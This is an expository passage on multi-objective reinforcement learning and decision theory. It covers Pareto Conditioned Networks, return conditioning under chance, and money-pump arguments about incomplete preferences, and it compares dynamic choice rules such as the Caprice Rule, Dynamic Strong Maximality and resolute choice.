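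With a single reward, random tie-breaking is harmless because tied actions have the same value, but in this task the tied actions differ on two objectives and the utility function is not a weighted sum. Always breaking ties in favor of the lower-numbered action reduced the number of trials that ended with the wrong policy by 1,493, almost 30% of the total. This rule slightly favors the move to B, but the opposite rule helped nearly as much, with 1,385 fewer failures. Neither rule eliminated the problem, because the agent's estimate of which action is best can change while it is still learning. Lowering one of the tied rewards by 0.0001 made almost every trial succeed.

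Overestimating every policy by the same amount can also change the choices of an agent with a nonlinear utility. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues added a constant to every objective of the ten undominated policies in a version of Deep Sea Treasure. The choices of an agent that maximized a weighted sum didn't change, for the same reason that accrued reward doesn't affect them. An agent with a time limit made many mistakes even when the constant was small. In one case, a policy that was slightly too slow appeared to meet the limit and rose from eighth to first in the agent's ranking.

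### Networks conditioned on a desired return

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (PCN), Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) instead train a network to predict which action the agent took in a given state when it went on to collect a given return. PCN does not need a utility function or a set of vectors for each state.

PCN starts with episodes of random actions. For each step of an episode, it stores the state, the vector of rewards from that step to the end, the number of steps left, and the action taken. The network learns to predict the action from the other three by supervised learning. Suppose an agent in the souring tree moves on and takes (5,1). The stored examples are "at the start, with (5,1) to come in two steps, move on" and "in the second state, with (5,1) to come in one step, take (5,1)".

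To use the trained network, a user picks a desired return **R** and a number of steps h. The agent takes the action in which the network has most confidence, receives the reward **r**, and updates both numbers:

$$\mathbf{R} \leftarrow \mathbf{R} - \mathbf{r}, \qquad h \leftarrow \max(h-1,\,1)$$

This is tracking by subtraction with a network in place of the stored sets.

Random episodes rarely have good returns, so PCN has to improve its own data. It picks an undominated return from the stored episodes, raises one objective by a random amount of at most one standard deviation, and runs a new episode with the result as the target. The network often generalizes well enough to do slightly better than before, and the new episode joins the data. Because storage is limited, PCN discards episodes whose returns are far from the undominated ones or close to many others. Otherwise the network would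 train on many copies of a few policies and forget the rest.

Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two other methods that don't assume a weighted sum. MONES learns a distribution from which it draws policies, and the Radial Algorithm trains a separate policy for each of several directions. The tasks were Deep Sea Treasure, a mining cart with two ores and a fuel cost, and a set of traffic lights that the agent controls from images. The table shows how far each method fell short of the front at its worst point, averaged over five runs:

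| Task | PCN | MONES | Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mining cart | 0.27 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

PCN also had the largest hypervolume in all three tasks, and in its best run on Deep Sea Treasure it found all ten undominated vectors. In a grid task with two to nine objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on worst-case shortfall with up to four objectives but did significantly worse with more. The Radial Algorithm required too much computation to run with more than five objectives.

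### What chance does to return conditioning

In the chance tree, every episode returns (10,0), (0,10) or (4,4). No episode returns (5,5), so PCN would never offer it to the user. If the user asks for it anyway, the target is still (5,5) after the toss, because the agent has received no reward. A network that follows its nearest examples then takes (4,4) on both branches, which is the dominated policy.

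Such a network would take (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails only if the user asked for something like (18,18), which is far beyond any return in its training data. Asking for (10,0) would also fail, because the nearest return available after tails is (4,4). The agent would then average (7,2), and its policy would be undominated but not what the user asked for.

Conditioning on a return can cause trouble even with a single decision. Suppose one action always pays (4,4), and another pays (6,6) one time in five and otherwise nothing. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the policy learned by this kind of training in terms of Bayes' rule. The paper (2025) considers vector returns and notes that users can apply the method to several objectives by setting the desired return. If β(a|s) is how often the agent took action a in state s in the data, and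 f is the probability density of the return that followed, then

$$\beta_{\mathbf{R}}(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{f(\mathbf{R} \mid s,a)}{f(\mathbf{R} \mid s)}$$

Only the gamble has ever returned (6,6), so an agent conditioned on (6,6) always gambles. Its average return is (1.2,1.2), which (4,4) dominates. When the requested return is (5,5) in the chance tree, the formula divides zero by zero, and the network has to extrapolate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that with single rewards, too, conditioning on a high return selects actions with a high upper tail, which need not have a high average. The method finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the requested return is consistent with what the best policy achieves.

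In *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) applied PCN to a stochastic model of how Belgium could leave its first lockdown. The agent traded infections or hospital admissions against lost social contacts, and learned to relax restrictions when admissions were low. Because the same action could now lead to different returns, they added noise to the returns during training. The noise makes the network less sensitive to small differences between episodes, but in the chance tree a slightly altered (4,4) would still be the closest match to (5,5).

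A more direct remedy is to condition on average returns. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) introduced ESPER, a method for single rewards that groups past episodes by the agent's behavior and replaces each episode's return with a learned average. The agent's average return is then often close to what the user requested. With vector returns, such a method could group episodes where the agent took (10,0) after heads with those where it took (0,10) after tails, and label them all (5,5). But each episode includes only one result of the coin flip, so the method could equally group (10,0) after heads with (4,4) after tails and label those episodes (7,2).

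*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) raises another objection, that the network may blend very different behaviors that have the same average return. Suppose the chance tree also offered (2,8) after heads and (8,2) after tails. That pair averages (5,5) too, so an agent conditioned on (5,5) might take (10,0) after heads and (8,2) after tails, which averages (9,1).

Recent networks often take more than a desired return as input. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) adds accrued rewards to the state of a single network so that it can correct unfairness between objectives during an episode. The network in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives both the remaining return and a vector of preference weights. Its design addresses noisy trajectories and a shortage of good examples,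 not random transitions. The weights could also help with random transitions, since an agent with equal weights averages (5,5) in the chance tree without having to split a target.

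## The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

Tracking algorithms treat a dominated policy as a failure to carry out the user's choice, but in the money-pump argument the fault lies in the agent's preferences. The argument is that rational preferences must be complete, because an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of acceptable choices and end up worse off than it needed to be.

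Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and the gap survives a slight worsening of A to A−. The argument then has five steps:

1. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them.
2. If there is a gap between two options, choosing either one is not irrational.
3. The agent can therefore swap A for B and then B for A− without making an irrational choice. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A.
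4. An agent that has rational preferences and knows every offer in advance cannot end up this way without making an irrational choice.
5. So rational preferences have no gaps, which means that they are complete.

This is the souring tree, with (3,3) as A, (5,1) as B and (2,2) as A−. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls it the single-souring money pump and credits it to a 1997 work by the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent must know the whole tree, because an agent that loses to a better-informed trader may lose from lack of information and not because of its preferences.

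The sweetening tree corresponds to a single-sweetening pump, where the agent can swap A for B and then B for an improved A. Only an agent that doesn't look ahead loses in this pump, so the argument against preferential gaps depends mainly on the souring tree.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

The best-known money pump targets cyclic preferences. In an example from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, someone is offered a full professorship at $5,000. They prefer this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which they prefer to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they also prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. A dean can charge them $20 for each move from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full. They end up with their original offer and $60 less.

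Someone who foresaw the last swap would stop after the first. But the dean can rearrange the offers. The candidate can first pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If they refuse, the dean offers them the associate professorship, and if they refuse that too, they choose between the assistant and full professorships. They would pick the assistant professorship at that last choice, but they prefer the associate professorship to it, so they would accept the second offer. They also prefer keeping the full professorship and paying $20 to becoming an associate professor, so they pay at the start, even though they could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

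A pump of this kind is forcing, meaning that rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. A pump is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could rationally do something else at some step. The single-souring pump is non-forcing because the agent may keep (3,3), or move on and take (5,1), without acting against any preference.

Gaps alone never produce a forcing pump. An undominated policy remains undominated in every state it reaches, so the agent's preferences never require abandoning it. To force a loss, the argument needs another principle that rules out some of the options the agent's preferences allow.

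### Gustafsson's defense of completeness

Gustafsson first distinguishes gaps from indifference. If the two led to the same behavior, an agent with gaps would be no easier to exploit than one with complete preferences. He therefore stipulates that a gap persists under some souring of at least one of the options. He also assumes that if it persists under some souring of one option, it persists under some souring of the other. Both conditions always hold under Pareto dominance.

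He then works out which choice in the souring tree is irrational, using four principles:

- An agent that knows the tree, turns down (3,3) and then takes (2,2) has made an irrational sequence of choices.
- If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, any irrational sequence of choices includes at least one irrational choice. He calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. This is Decision-Tree Separability.
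- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Suppose an agent with rational beliefs and preferences moves on and then takes (2,2). One of these two choices must be irrational. It cannot be taking (2,2), since (3,3) is no longer available and the agent does not prefer (5,1) to (2,2). So moving on was irrational. By the last principle, moving on would have been just as irrational if the agent had then taken (5,1).

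Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent that can have an option now should not give it up for a choice between a souring of that option and something it does not prefer to the souring. An agent that follows this rule takes (3,3) and avoids the single-souring pump.

The rule doesn't protect the agent in every case. In a pump due to Peter Hammond, the agent must pick one of two branches, each containing a soured version of an option on the other. For example, one branch could offer (2,2) or (5,1) and the other (3,3) or (4,1). Whichever branch the agent picks, it may end up with the soured option, but this pump is also non-forcing.

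Gustafsson's own pump makes the agent lose because it follows the rule of precaution. In a numerical version, the agent starts with (4,4) and knows that it will face up to four offers:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | gets (3,3) | hears the second offer |
| Second | gets (2,2) | hears the third offer |
| Third | gets (6,1) | hears the fourth offer |
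| Fourth | gets (5,1) | keeps (4,4) |

The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it might take (5,1) or keep (4,4), since neither dominates the other. At the third offer, accepting gives (6,1). Refusing could lead to (5,1), which is worse, or to (4,4), which the agent does not prefer to (6,1). Precaution therefore requires it to accept. At the second offer, the agent can accept (2,2) or refuse and get (6,1) at the third, and it might do either. At the first offer, accepting gives (3,3). Refusing could lead to (2,2), which is worse, or to (6,1), which the agent does not prefer to (3,3). Precaution again requires it to accept. The agent ends up with (3,3), though it could have kept (4,4) by refusing all four offers.

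Given the rule of precaution, this pump is forcing. If the gaps are wide enough, a trader can chain many such pumps and get the agent to pay a large sum at the start to be rid of them all.

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind the argument. The assumptions about foresight are fairly weak. The agent must know the decision tree and predict its own choices, but it needs to trust its future rationality only at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. Separability, the assumption about past choices, is much stronger because it makes those choices irrelevant unless they affect what the agent can still get.

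The rule of precaution also conflicts with ordinary looking ahead. If the agent compared the vectors attainable after each action, it would see that (4,4) is still attainable after refusing the first offer, so accepting (3,3) is dominated. It could then refuse every offer without acting against any preference. Gustafsson can reply that he derived the rule from principles that are plausible on their own, and that if gaps combined with those principles lead to a loss, we must reject the gaps. Someone who finds gaps harmless can take the same pump as a reason to reject one of the principles instead.

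### Objections and replies

One objection to the conclusion is that no agent could rank every possible pair of options. Gustafsson replies that completeness requires only that the agent be able to rank a pair when the need arises. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers entered without storing every sum.

Others question whether preference gaps cause any trouble for choice. Philosophers often argue that gaps exist by showing that a small improvement to one option does not create a preference. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show a problem for rational choice, and arguably would do so only if the underlying relation were complete. However, this conclusion concerns single choices, and a money pump needs at least two.

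One objection to step 4 is that an agent who is merely permitted to lose is not being exploited. Gustafsson accepts that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, because the agent may stop after the first swap, in which case the trader has only exchanged (5,1) for (3,3). But Gustafsson still considers the losing sequence irrational, and Rational Decomposition then implies that one of the choices is irrational or that the agent's beliefs or preferences are.

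The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. The first puts B above A and A above A−, and the second puts A above A− and A− above B. In the souring tree, the first ranking results from giving the first objective a weight above 0.5, and the second from giving it a weight below 0.25. Swapping A for B is an improvement under the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement under the second, but together the swaps take the agent from A to A−, which is worse under both.

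Gustafsson replies that this agent is shortsighted, because it judges the first swap without considering the second. Rabinowicz suggested assuming that the agent is almost certain it will keep B. Gustafsson responds that an agent acts only at particular moments, so if none of its choices is irrational when it makes them, the irrationality of the sequence cannot prevent the loss.

But the agent could base its choice on more than its current preferences. If it remembers turning down (3,3), it can refuse (2,2) for that reason. This violates Decision-Tree Separability. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that even the foresighted agents in Gustafsson's book obey this principle. Chang and the economist Michael Mandler have both defended agents that take their past choices into account. Mandler holds that we should judge rationality by outcomes, and that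 an agent does not need complete preferences if it never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

Gustafsson regards this use of memory as a sunk-cost error. By the second step, (3,3) is gone, and he thinks only the agent's preference between the remaining options should matter. But the comparison with sunk costs is not exact. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket spends the evening in a way they now consider worse. An agent with no preference between (5,1) and (2,2) can pick (5,1) because it once turned down (3,3), without choosing an option it considers worse.

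Separability also matters for an agent that has a fixed tie-breaking rule and is certain that it will take (5,1). Moving on seems safe for this agent, but the rule of precaution still forbids it. Gustafsson notes that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes. He adds that anyone who thinks the agent must later stick to its tie-breaking rule is rejecting separability.

Another way to make past choices matter is to redescribe the outcomes. The agent could treat "(2,2) after turning down (3,3)" as a different outcome from plain (2,2), and prefer (5,1) to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this because, without some limit on redescription, any behavior would count as consistent, even that of the candidate who keeps paying the dean. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference, and he denies that an agent could rationally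 care about a missed alternative. The objection does not apply to an agent that values (2,2) as before and uses its memory only to choose between options when it has no preference between them.

### Do theorems require completeness?

Gustafsson argues that completeness is a requirement of rationality. In AI safety, people have often drawn a prediction from money pumps instead. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow dominated policies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. They then infer that advanced AI systems will act this way. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley checks the theorems that people have cited for this claim and finds that none of them supports it:

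| Theorem | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | Completeness is one of the axioms, and dominated policies play no part |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | Dominated policies play no part |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break certain rules | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
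| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It also concerns beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete, so it cannot show that they must be. The money pump for completeness does not assume completeness, but it relies on contestable principles such as separability, so Thornley does not count its conclusion as a theorem. He notes that an agent can avoid such pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down.

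Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, two other axioms of expected utility theory, assume completeness, so if the defense of completeness fails, his case for the rest of the theory is incomplete. For the remaining axiom, continuity, he offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument.

Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that a trader could supply what the complete class theorem lacks. They argue that an agent with a gap between two goods has no preference between them, so it would have no grounds to object if the trader swapped them in whichever direction suited the scheme. But the agent would have no grounds to accept the swap either, and it may turn down every such offer, so the trader cannot rely on it to trade.

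Even a convincing money pump would not establish that AI systems will have complete preferences. That prediction also assumes that developers and competition will remove exploitable preferences. Organizations under strong competitive pressure do not seem to have removed theirs. For example, company boards still vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences.

An exploiter would have to know the system's preferences, have the right goods to trade and expect to profit. Most exploitation works by other means, such as fraud, threats and better information, and complete preferences don't protect against these. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that developers could put into other abilities, and maximizing expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world requires too much computation.

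These points apply best to losses that require a trader. An agent can also follow a dominated policy through its own moves, as agents do in the grid tasks of reinforcement learning. Training that rewards performance on every objective would tend to correct this, most strongly in situations that a system often encounters. Systems could avoid dominated policies in those situations by choosing differently while keeping their preferences incomplete.

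### Opaque sweetening

Gaps can also cause trouble in a single choice between gambles, as in the coin tosses between careers as a lawyer and a poet. The philosopher Caspar Hare described this puzzle, called opaque sweetening, in 2010. With value vectors in place of careers, the two gambles might be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | (3,3) | (5,1) |
| Flipped gamble | (6,1) | (4,4) |

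The flipped gamble has the same probabilities as the plain one but better outcomes: (6,1) instead of (5,1), and (4,4) instead of (3,3). The principle of stochastic dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer it. But if the coin lands heads, the agent has no preference between (6,1) and (3,3), and if it lands tails, the agent has none between (4,4) and (5,1). A rival principle, statewise maximality, allows the agent to have no preference between the gambles, because the agent is certain not to prefer the flipped gamble's result.

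The main argument for statewise maximality is that the agent may defer to what it would think if it knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives (4,4) on heads and (3,3) on tails, and another gives the reverse. The agent knows it will prefer one result to the other once the coin has landed, but it should still be indifferent between the gambles beforehand.

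A stronger principle would require the agent to prefer a gamble that is better in some states and not worse in any. Ryan Doody rejects this requirement, though he accepts that the agent may choose such a gamble. Francis and Gustafsson show that the requirement leads to cycles. Suppose there are three equally likely states and A+ is an improved version of A. The gambles (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+) give the agent the listed outcomes in states 1, 2 and 3. The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, the second is better than the third in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3. Every other comparison is a gap, so the agent would have to prefer each gamble to the next and the last to the first.

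Their direct argument for stochastic dominance uses an outcome C that is worse than both A and B on every objective, such as (0,0). They assume that an agent is indifferent about which side of a fair coin brings A and which brings C, and likewise for B and C. These assumptions involve no gaps. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
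| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | C | B | A |
| G3 | B | C | A |
| G4 | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping C with A or B between two states. If the agent ignores states in which two gambles have the same outcome when comparing them, it is indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 differ only in which state brings A and which brings B, so the agent must be indifferent about which side of a coin brings A and which brings B.

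In the opaque sweetening case, this makes the plain gamble exactly as good as one that pays (5,1) on heads and (3,3) on tails. The flipped gamble is better than that gamble whichever way the coin lands.

Agents that compare value vectors reach the same conclusion more quickly, because the plain gamble averages (4,2) and the flipped gamble averages (5,2.5).

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use gambles to argue against gaps. Their first premise is Negative Dominance, on which one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Their second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Together with modest further assumptions, these principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in moral value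 and in what is good for a person. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, so they would not accept the argument.

In the souring tree, the agent ends up with something worse than an option it could have had for certain, and remembering that option is enough to prevent the loss. In opaque sweetening, the agent has no past choice to remember. However the coin lands, the plain gamble's result is not worse than the flipped gamble's would have been. The dispute is about how preferences over outcomes should extend to gambles, and a rule for sequences of choices cannot settle it.

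## Rules for choosing over time and how each fares

Maximality determines which options an agent may take from one menu. To act in a tree of decisions, the agent also needs a rule about how far to look ahead, what to remember and when to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well. The rules that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed to prevent this give quite different results on the souring, sweetening and chance trees.

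### Judging one offer or one action at a time

The most cautious rule is to keep what one has and swap it only for something strictly better. Some agents in *Why Not Subagents?* follow this rule. For example, an agent with no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza will not trade either for the other. Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead such agents to play dominated strategies.

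This agent keeps (3,3) in the souring tree, which is fine, but it also keeps (2,2) in the sweetening tree, which is dominated. In the chance tree, the rule's result depends only on what the agent holds by default after the toss, even though the options are the same. If it holds (4,4) on both branches, it refuses (10,0) and (0,10) and follows the dominated policy. If it holds (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails, it keeps those and averages (5,5).

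Naive choice uses no default and looks ahead. In every state, the agent considers the continuations still available, picks one it finds acceptable and takes its first step, regardless of what it picked before. This amounts to taking any undominated action. The rule is safe in the sweetening tree, but it permits (2,2) in the souring tree and (4,4) on both branches of the chance tree.

### Remembering what was turned down

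Under Thornley's remedy, the Caprice Rule, an agent that has turned down an option X will not later choose any option it strictly disprefers to X. An agent that moves on in the souring tree has turned down (3,3), so it cannot take (2,2) and is left with (5,1).

The rule does not replace looking ahead. If an agent in the sweetening tree considers one offer at a time and keeps (2,2), it has turned down only (5,1), which is not better than (2,2), and it never learns about (3,3).

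It also matters what counts as an option. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) imagines two bookies before a tennis match. The first offers a £1 bet that pays £3 if Paolini wins, and the second then offers a £1 bet that pays £3 if she loses. Buying both guarantees a profit of £1. But suppose the agent can say only that her chance of winning is between 20% and 80%. The expected profit on each bet alone then ranges from −£0.40 to £1.40, so the agent has no preference between buying it and declining it. It may decline both and miss the guaranteed £1.

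If the agent remembers only that it declined the first bet, the Caprice Rule doesn't help, because ending with nothing is not worse than holding that bet. But ending with nothing is worse than buying both bets, which the agent could have done before it declined the first. If plans count as options, the agent has turned down the plan to buy both, so the rule requires it to buy the second bet.

With this broader reading and enough foresight, the rule always works in trees without chance. Suppose the agent adds the rewards it has already received to each continuation and ignores any total that is worse than one it has turned down. From the rest, it aims for a total that no available alternative dominates. Such a total always exists, because the one that justified the agent's last step is still available. By the end, the agent has turned down every other total at some step, so none of them can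 dominate the one it gets.

The same reasoning applies to Gustafsson's four-offer pump. An agent that looks ahead refuses the first two offers and may then accept (6,1). If it refuses (6,1) too, the Caprice Rule forbids (5,1), so it keeps (4,4).

In the chance tree, the agent has turned nothing down before the toss, so the Caprice Rule permits (4,4) on both branches.

Memory begins to help if the agent faces the tree twice and compares its possible totals with those it could have had by choosing differently. Suppose it takes (4,4) after heads, and the second toss comes up tails. It can finish with (8,8) or (4,14). The rule excludes (8,8) because taking (10,0) in the first round would have let the agent finish with (10,10), which dominates it. If the second toss comes up heads instead, the rule allows the agent to take (4,4) again, because the alternatives to (8,8) are (14,4) and (20,0), and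 neither dominates it.

### Backward induction with ties

Under sophisticated choice, the agent reasons backward from the end of the tree. It predicts what it will choose in the last states and treats only those outcomes as attainable when it considers earlier states. With gaps, the agent may not be able to make a single prediction. In the second state of the souring tree, for example, it could take either (5,1) or (2,2).

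In 1995 Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed splitting the problem at such points. The agent solves one version of the problem for each option it might take, then compares the solutions. In the souring tree there are two versions:

- If the agent would take (5,1) in the second state, it may take (3,3) now or move on.
- If it would take (2,2) in the second state, it must take (3,3) now.

The solutions are therefore (3,3) and (5,1). In the sweetening tree, the version that assumes (5,1) also permits keeping (2,2), but the final comparison removes (2,2) because the version that assumes (3,3) yields something better. The chance tree has four versions, one for each pair of choices, with solutions worth (5,5), (7,2), (2,7) and (4,4), and the final comparison removes (4,4).

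This protects the agent only if it later makes the choice that the chosen version assumed. An agent that moves on in the souring tree because it "would take (5,1)" can still take (2,2) if it then decides afresh. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* reports that Rabinowicz's agents stay with a plan unless they have "a positive reason for deviation". A gap gives them no such reason, so they are already committed to their plans in a weak sense.

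The number of versions also grows quickly. If a fair coin toss comes before each of three choices, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible situations in which the agent may have to choose, one for each sequence of tosses so far. With two acceptable options in each, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 versions to solve.

Splitting can fail when preferences aren't transitive. For example, suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B, prefers C to B, and has no preference between A and C. It can take A now, or move on and choose between B and C. Working backward, it predicts that it would choose C, then compares A with C alone, so it may take A. But an agent that compared all three together could have reason to reject A, because A is exactly as good as B, and B is worse than C. This can't happen with value vectors under Pareto dominance, where only identical vectors are equally good. *Dynamic Consistency with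 Preferential Gaps*, a talk abstract by Petersen, lists as a general result that maximality and backward induction do not guarantee consistency over time, even if preferences contain no cycles.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen described resolute choice in a 1990 book. The agent picks its favorite plan at the start, assuming it will carry the plan out, and then does so. Because it compares whole policies once, it can follow only the policies worth (3,3) or (5,1) in the souring and sweetening trees. In the chance tree it can follow any policy except the one worth (4,4). A tracking algorithm in reinforcement learning is a form of resolute choice, because the user chooses the target vector and the agent keeps to it.

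### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen wanted a rule to protect an agent without requiring it to act against its preferences. He started from Richard Bradley's choice rule, strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every option it likes less than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option it regards as exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. In the example of A, B and C, it eliminates B and then A. Under Pareto dominance the second step changes nothing, so strong maximality permits exactly the undominated vectors.

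Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) permits a plan in a given state if it meets two conditions:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among the plans available in that state.
2. No other such plan was previously better than it.

In the second state of the souring tree, (2,2) meets the first condition but fails the second, because the plan of taking (3,3) was better. If there is no chance involved and preferences are transitive, DSM therefore permits the same policies as the Caprice Rule with foresight. Petersen describes the second condition as a partial tie-breaker, since it only narrows down options the agent already finds acceptable.

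He calls an agent invulnerable if neither forcing nor non-forcing pumps can make it lose. His results rest on several assumptions:

- Suzumura consistency: the agent never has a strict preference within a circle of weak preferences. This is weaker than transitivity.
- Material Planning: a plan that passes through a chance event assigns a continuation to each result, and the agent values the plan by averaging over those results.
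- Preference Stability: the agent compares two continuations in the same way before and after it reaches the state where they begin.
- Plan-Independent Probabilities: the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

| How the agent chooses | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong maximality, one step at a time | Suzumura consistency, no chance | No forcing pump works |
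| DSM, replanning in each state | No chance | A plan is acceptable now exactly when its continuation is acceptable later |
| DSM, replanning in each state | Material Planning, Preference Stability, Plan-Independent Probabilities | The same, with chance |
| Strong maximality, backward induction with splitting | Suzumura consistency | No guarantee against non-forcing pumps |
| DSM, backward induction with splitting | Suzumura consistency, no chance | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
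| DSM, backward induction | Material Planning, Preference Stability | A plan is acceptable now exactly when it is acceptable in the next state, with chance |

The last result covers problems such as Sequential Transparent Newcomb, where an event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen omits a proof for resolute agents because they carry out their plan by definition.

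The statements above come from Petersen's online essay. He has since revised the paper, and notes that he has not updated most of the essay's main text to match. The journal version, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, assumes transitive preferences. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it characterizes the most permissive choice rule of its kind for agents with such preferences.

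### Replanning after the coin toss

In the essay, Petersen writes that an agent using DSM can keep re-evaluating its plans without ending up worse than it began. He is writing about trees without chance, but the third result in the table seems to extend the claim to trees with chance. The following check, which is not from the essay, tests this on the chance tree using only the definition above.

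The tree meets all the assumptions of the third result. The coin is fair whatever the agent plans, the agent values each policy by its average vector, and it compares vectors by dominance both before and after the toss. Before the toss, the acceptable plans are those worth (5,5), (7,2) and (2,7).

Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent replans. Both (10,0) and (4,4) are strongly maximal among the remaining options, so (4,4) meets the first condition. It also meets the second, at least if the agent compares continuations, because before the toss the agent had no preference between getting (10,0) and getting (4,4) after heads, given the same choice after tails. The same reasoning permits (4,4) after tails. An agent that replans may therefore take (4,4) either way, and (5,5) dominates that policy.

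On this reading, half of the third result is false. An acceptable plan always has acceptable continuations, but an acceptable continuation can also belong to an unacceptable plan. For example, taking (4,4) after heads is part of both the plan worth (2,7), which is acceptable, and the plan worth (4,4), which is not. Calling that continuation either acceptable or unacceptable therefore conflicts with the verdict on one of the plans.

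Petersen could avoid the counterexample by requiring a plan to include instructions for the branch that did not occur. After heads, the agent could then reject "(4,4) after heads and (4,4) after tails", because that plan is worse than the one worth (5,5). The result would then hold in this tree, but the agent's behavior across the two branches could still amount to the dominated policy. After heads, it could adopt the plan worth (2,7) and take (4,4). After tails, it could adopt the plan worth (7,2) and again take (4,4). Both plans are acceptable, and the agent would be following each of them correctly.

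The agent is safe if it chooses one acceptable plan before the toss and keeps it. DSM with backward induction selects such a plan, but running the procedure again after the toss causes the same problem. For an agent that replans, DSM alone therefore prevents the loss in the souring tree but not in the chance tree.

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) is about the property missing here. Roughly, a rule is subtree perfect if solving the whole tree gives the same choices within any part as solving that part by itself. The paper credits Rabinowicz with connecting this property to separability, the principle Gustafsson needs for his money pump.

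The table shows which dominated policies each rule permits:

| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree | Chance tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only for a strict improvement | none | (2,2) | (4,4), if that is the default on both branches |
| Take any undominated action | (2,2) | none | (4,4) |
| Caprice Rule, with foresight | none | none | (4,4) |
| DSM, replanning in each state | none | none | (4,4) |
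| Backward induction with splitting, solution carried out | none | none | none |
| Resolute choice | none | none | none |

The two rules that pass every test require the agent to carry out a plan that it picked before the toss.

### Does commitment require acting against preference?

The standard objection to resolute choice is that the agent must sometimes act against its current preference. In the Space Traders problem, for example, the best deterministic policy returns by the indirect route, but at the other planet the agent's rule favors the direct one. A resolute agent must override that preference. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a chapter of his book. Separability would also rule it out, because a resolute agent's choice depends on a plan it made earlier.

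The complaint is much weaker for an agent that compares value vectors by dominance. Every continuation of an undominated policy is undominated in the states that the policy reaches, so an agent following the plan never has to take something worse than an available alternative. An agent that follows the plan worth (5,5) takes (10,0) after heads. It does not prefer (4,4) to (10,0), so the plan only settles a choice that its preferences left open. Likewise, a person in the lawyer and poet example can plan to be a poet with an extra dollar on heads and a lawyer with an extra dollar on tails, and will not regard the planned career as worse after either result.

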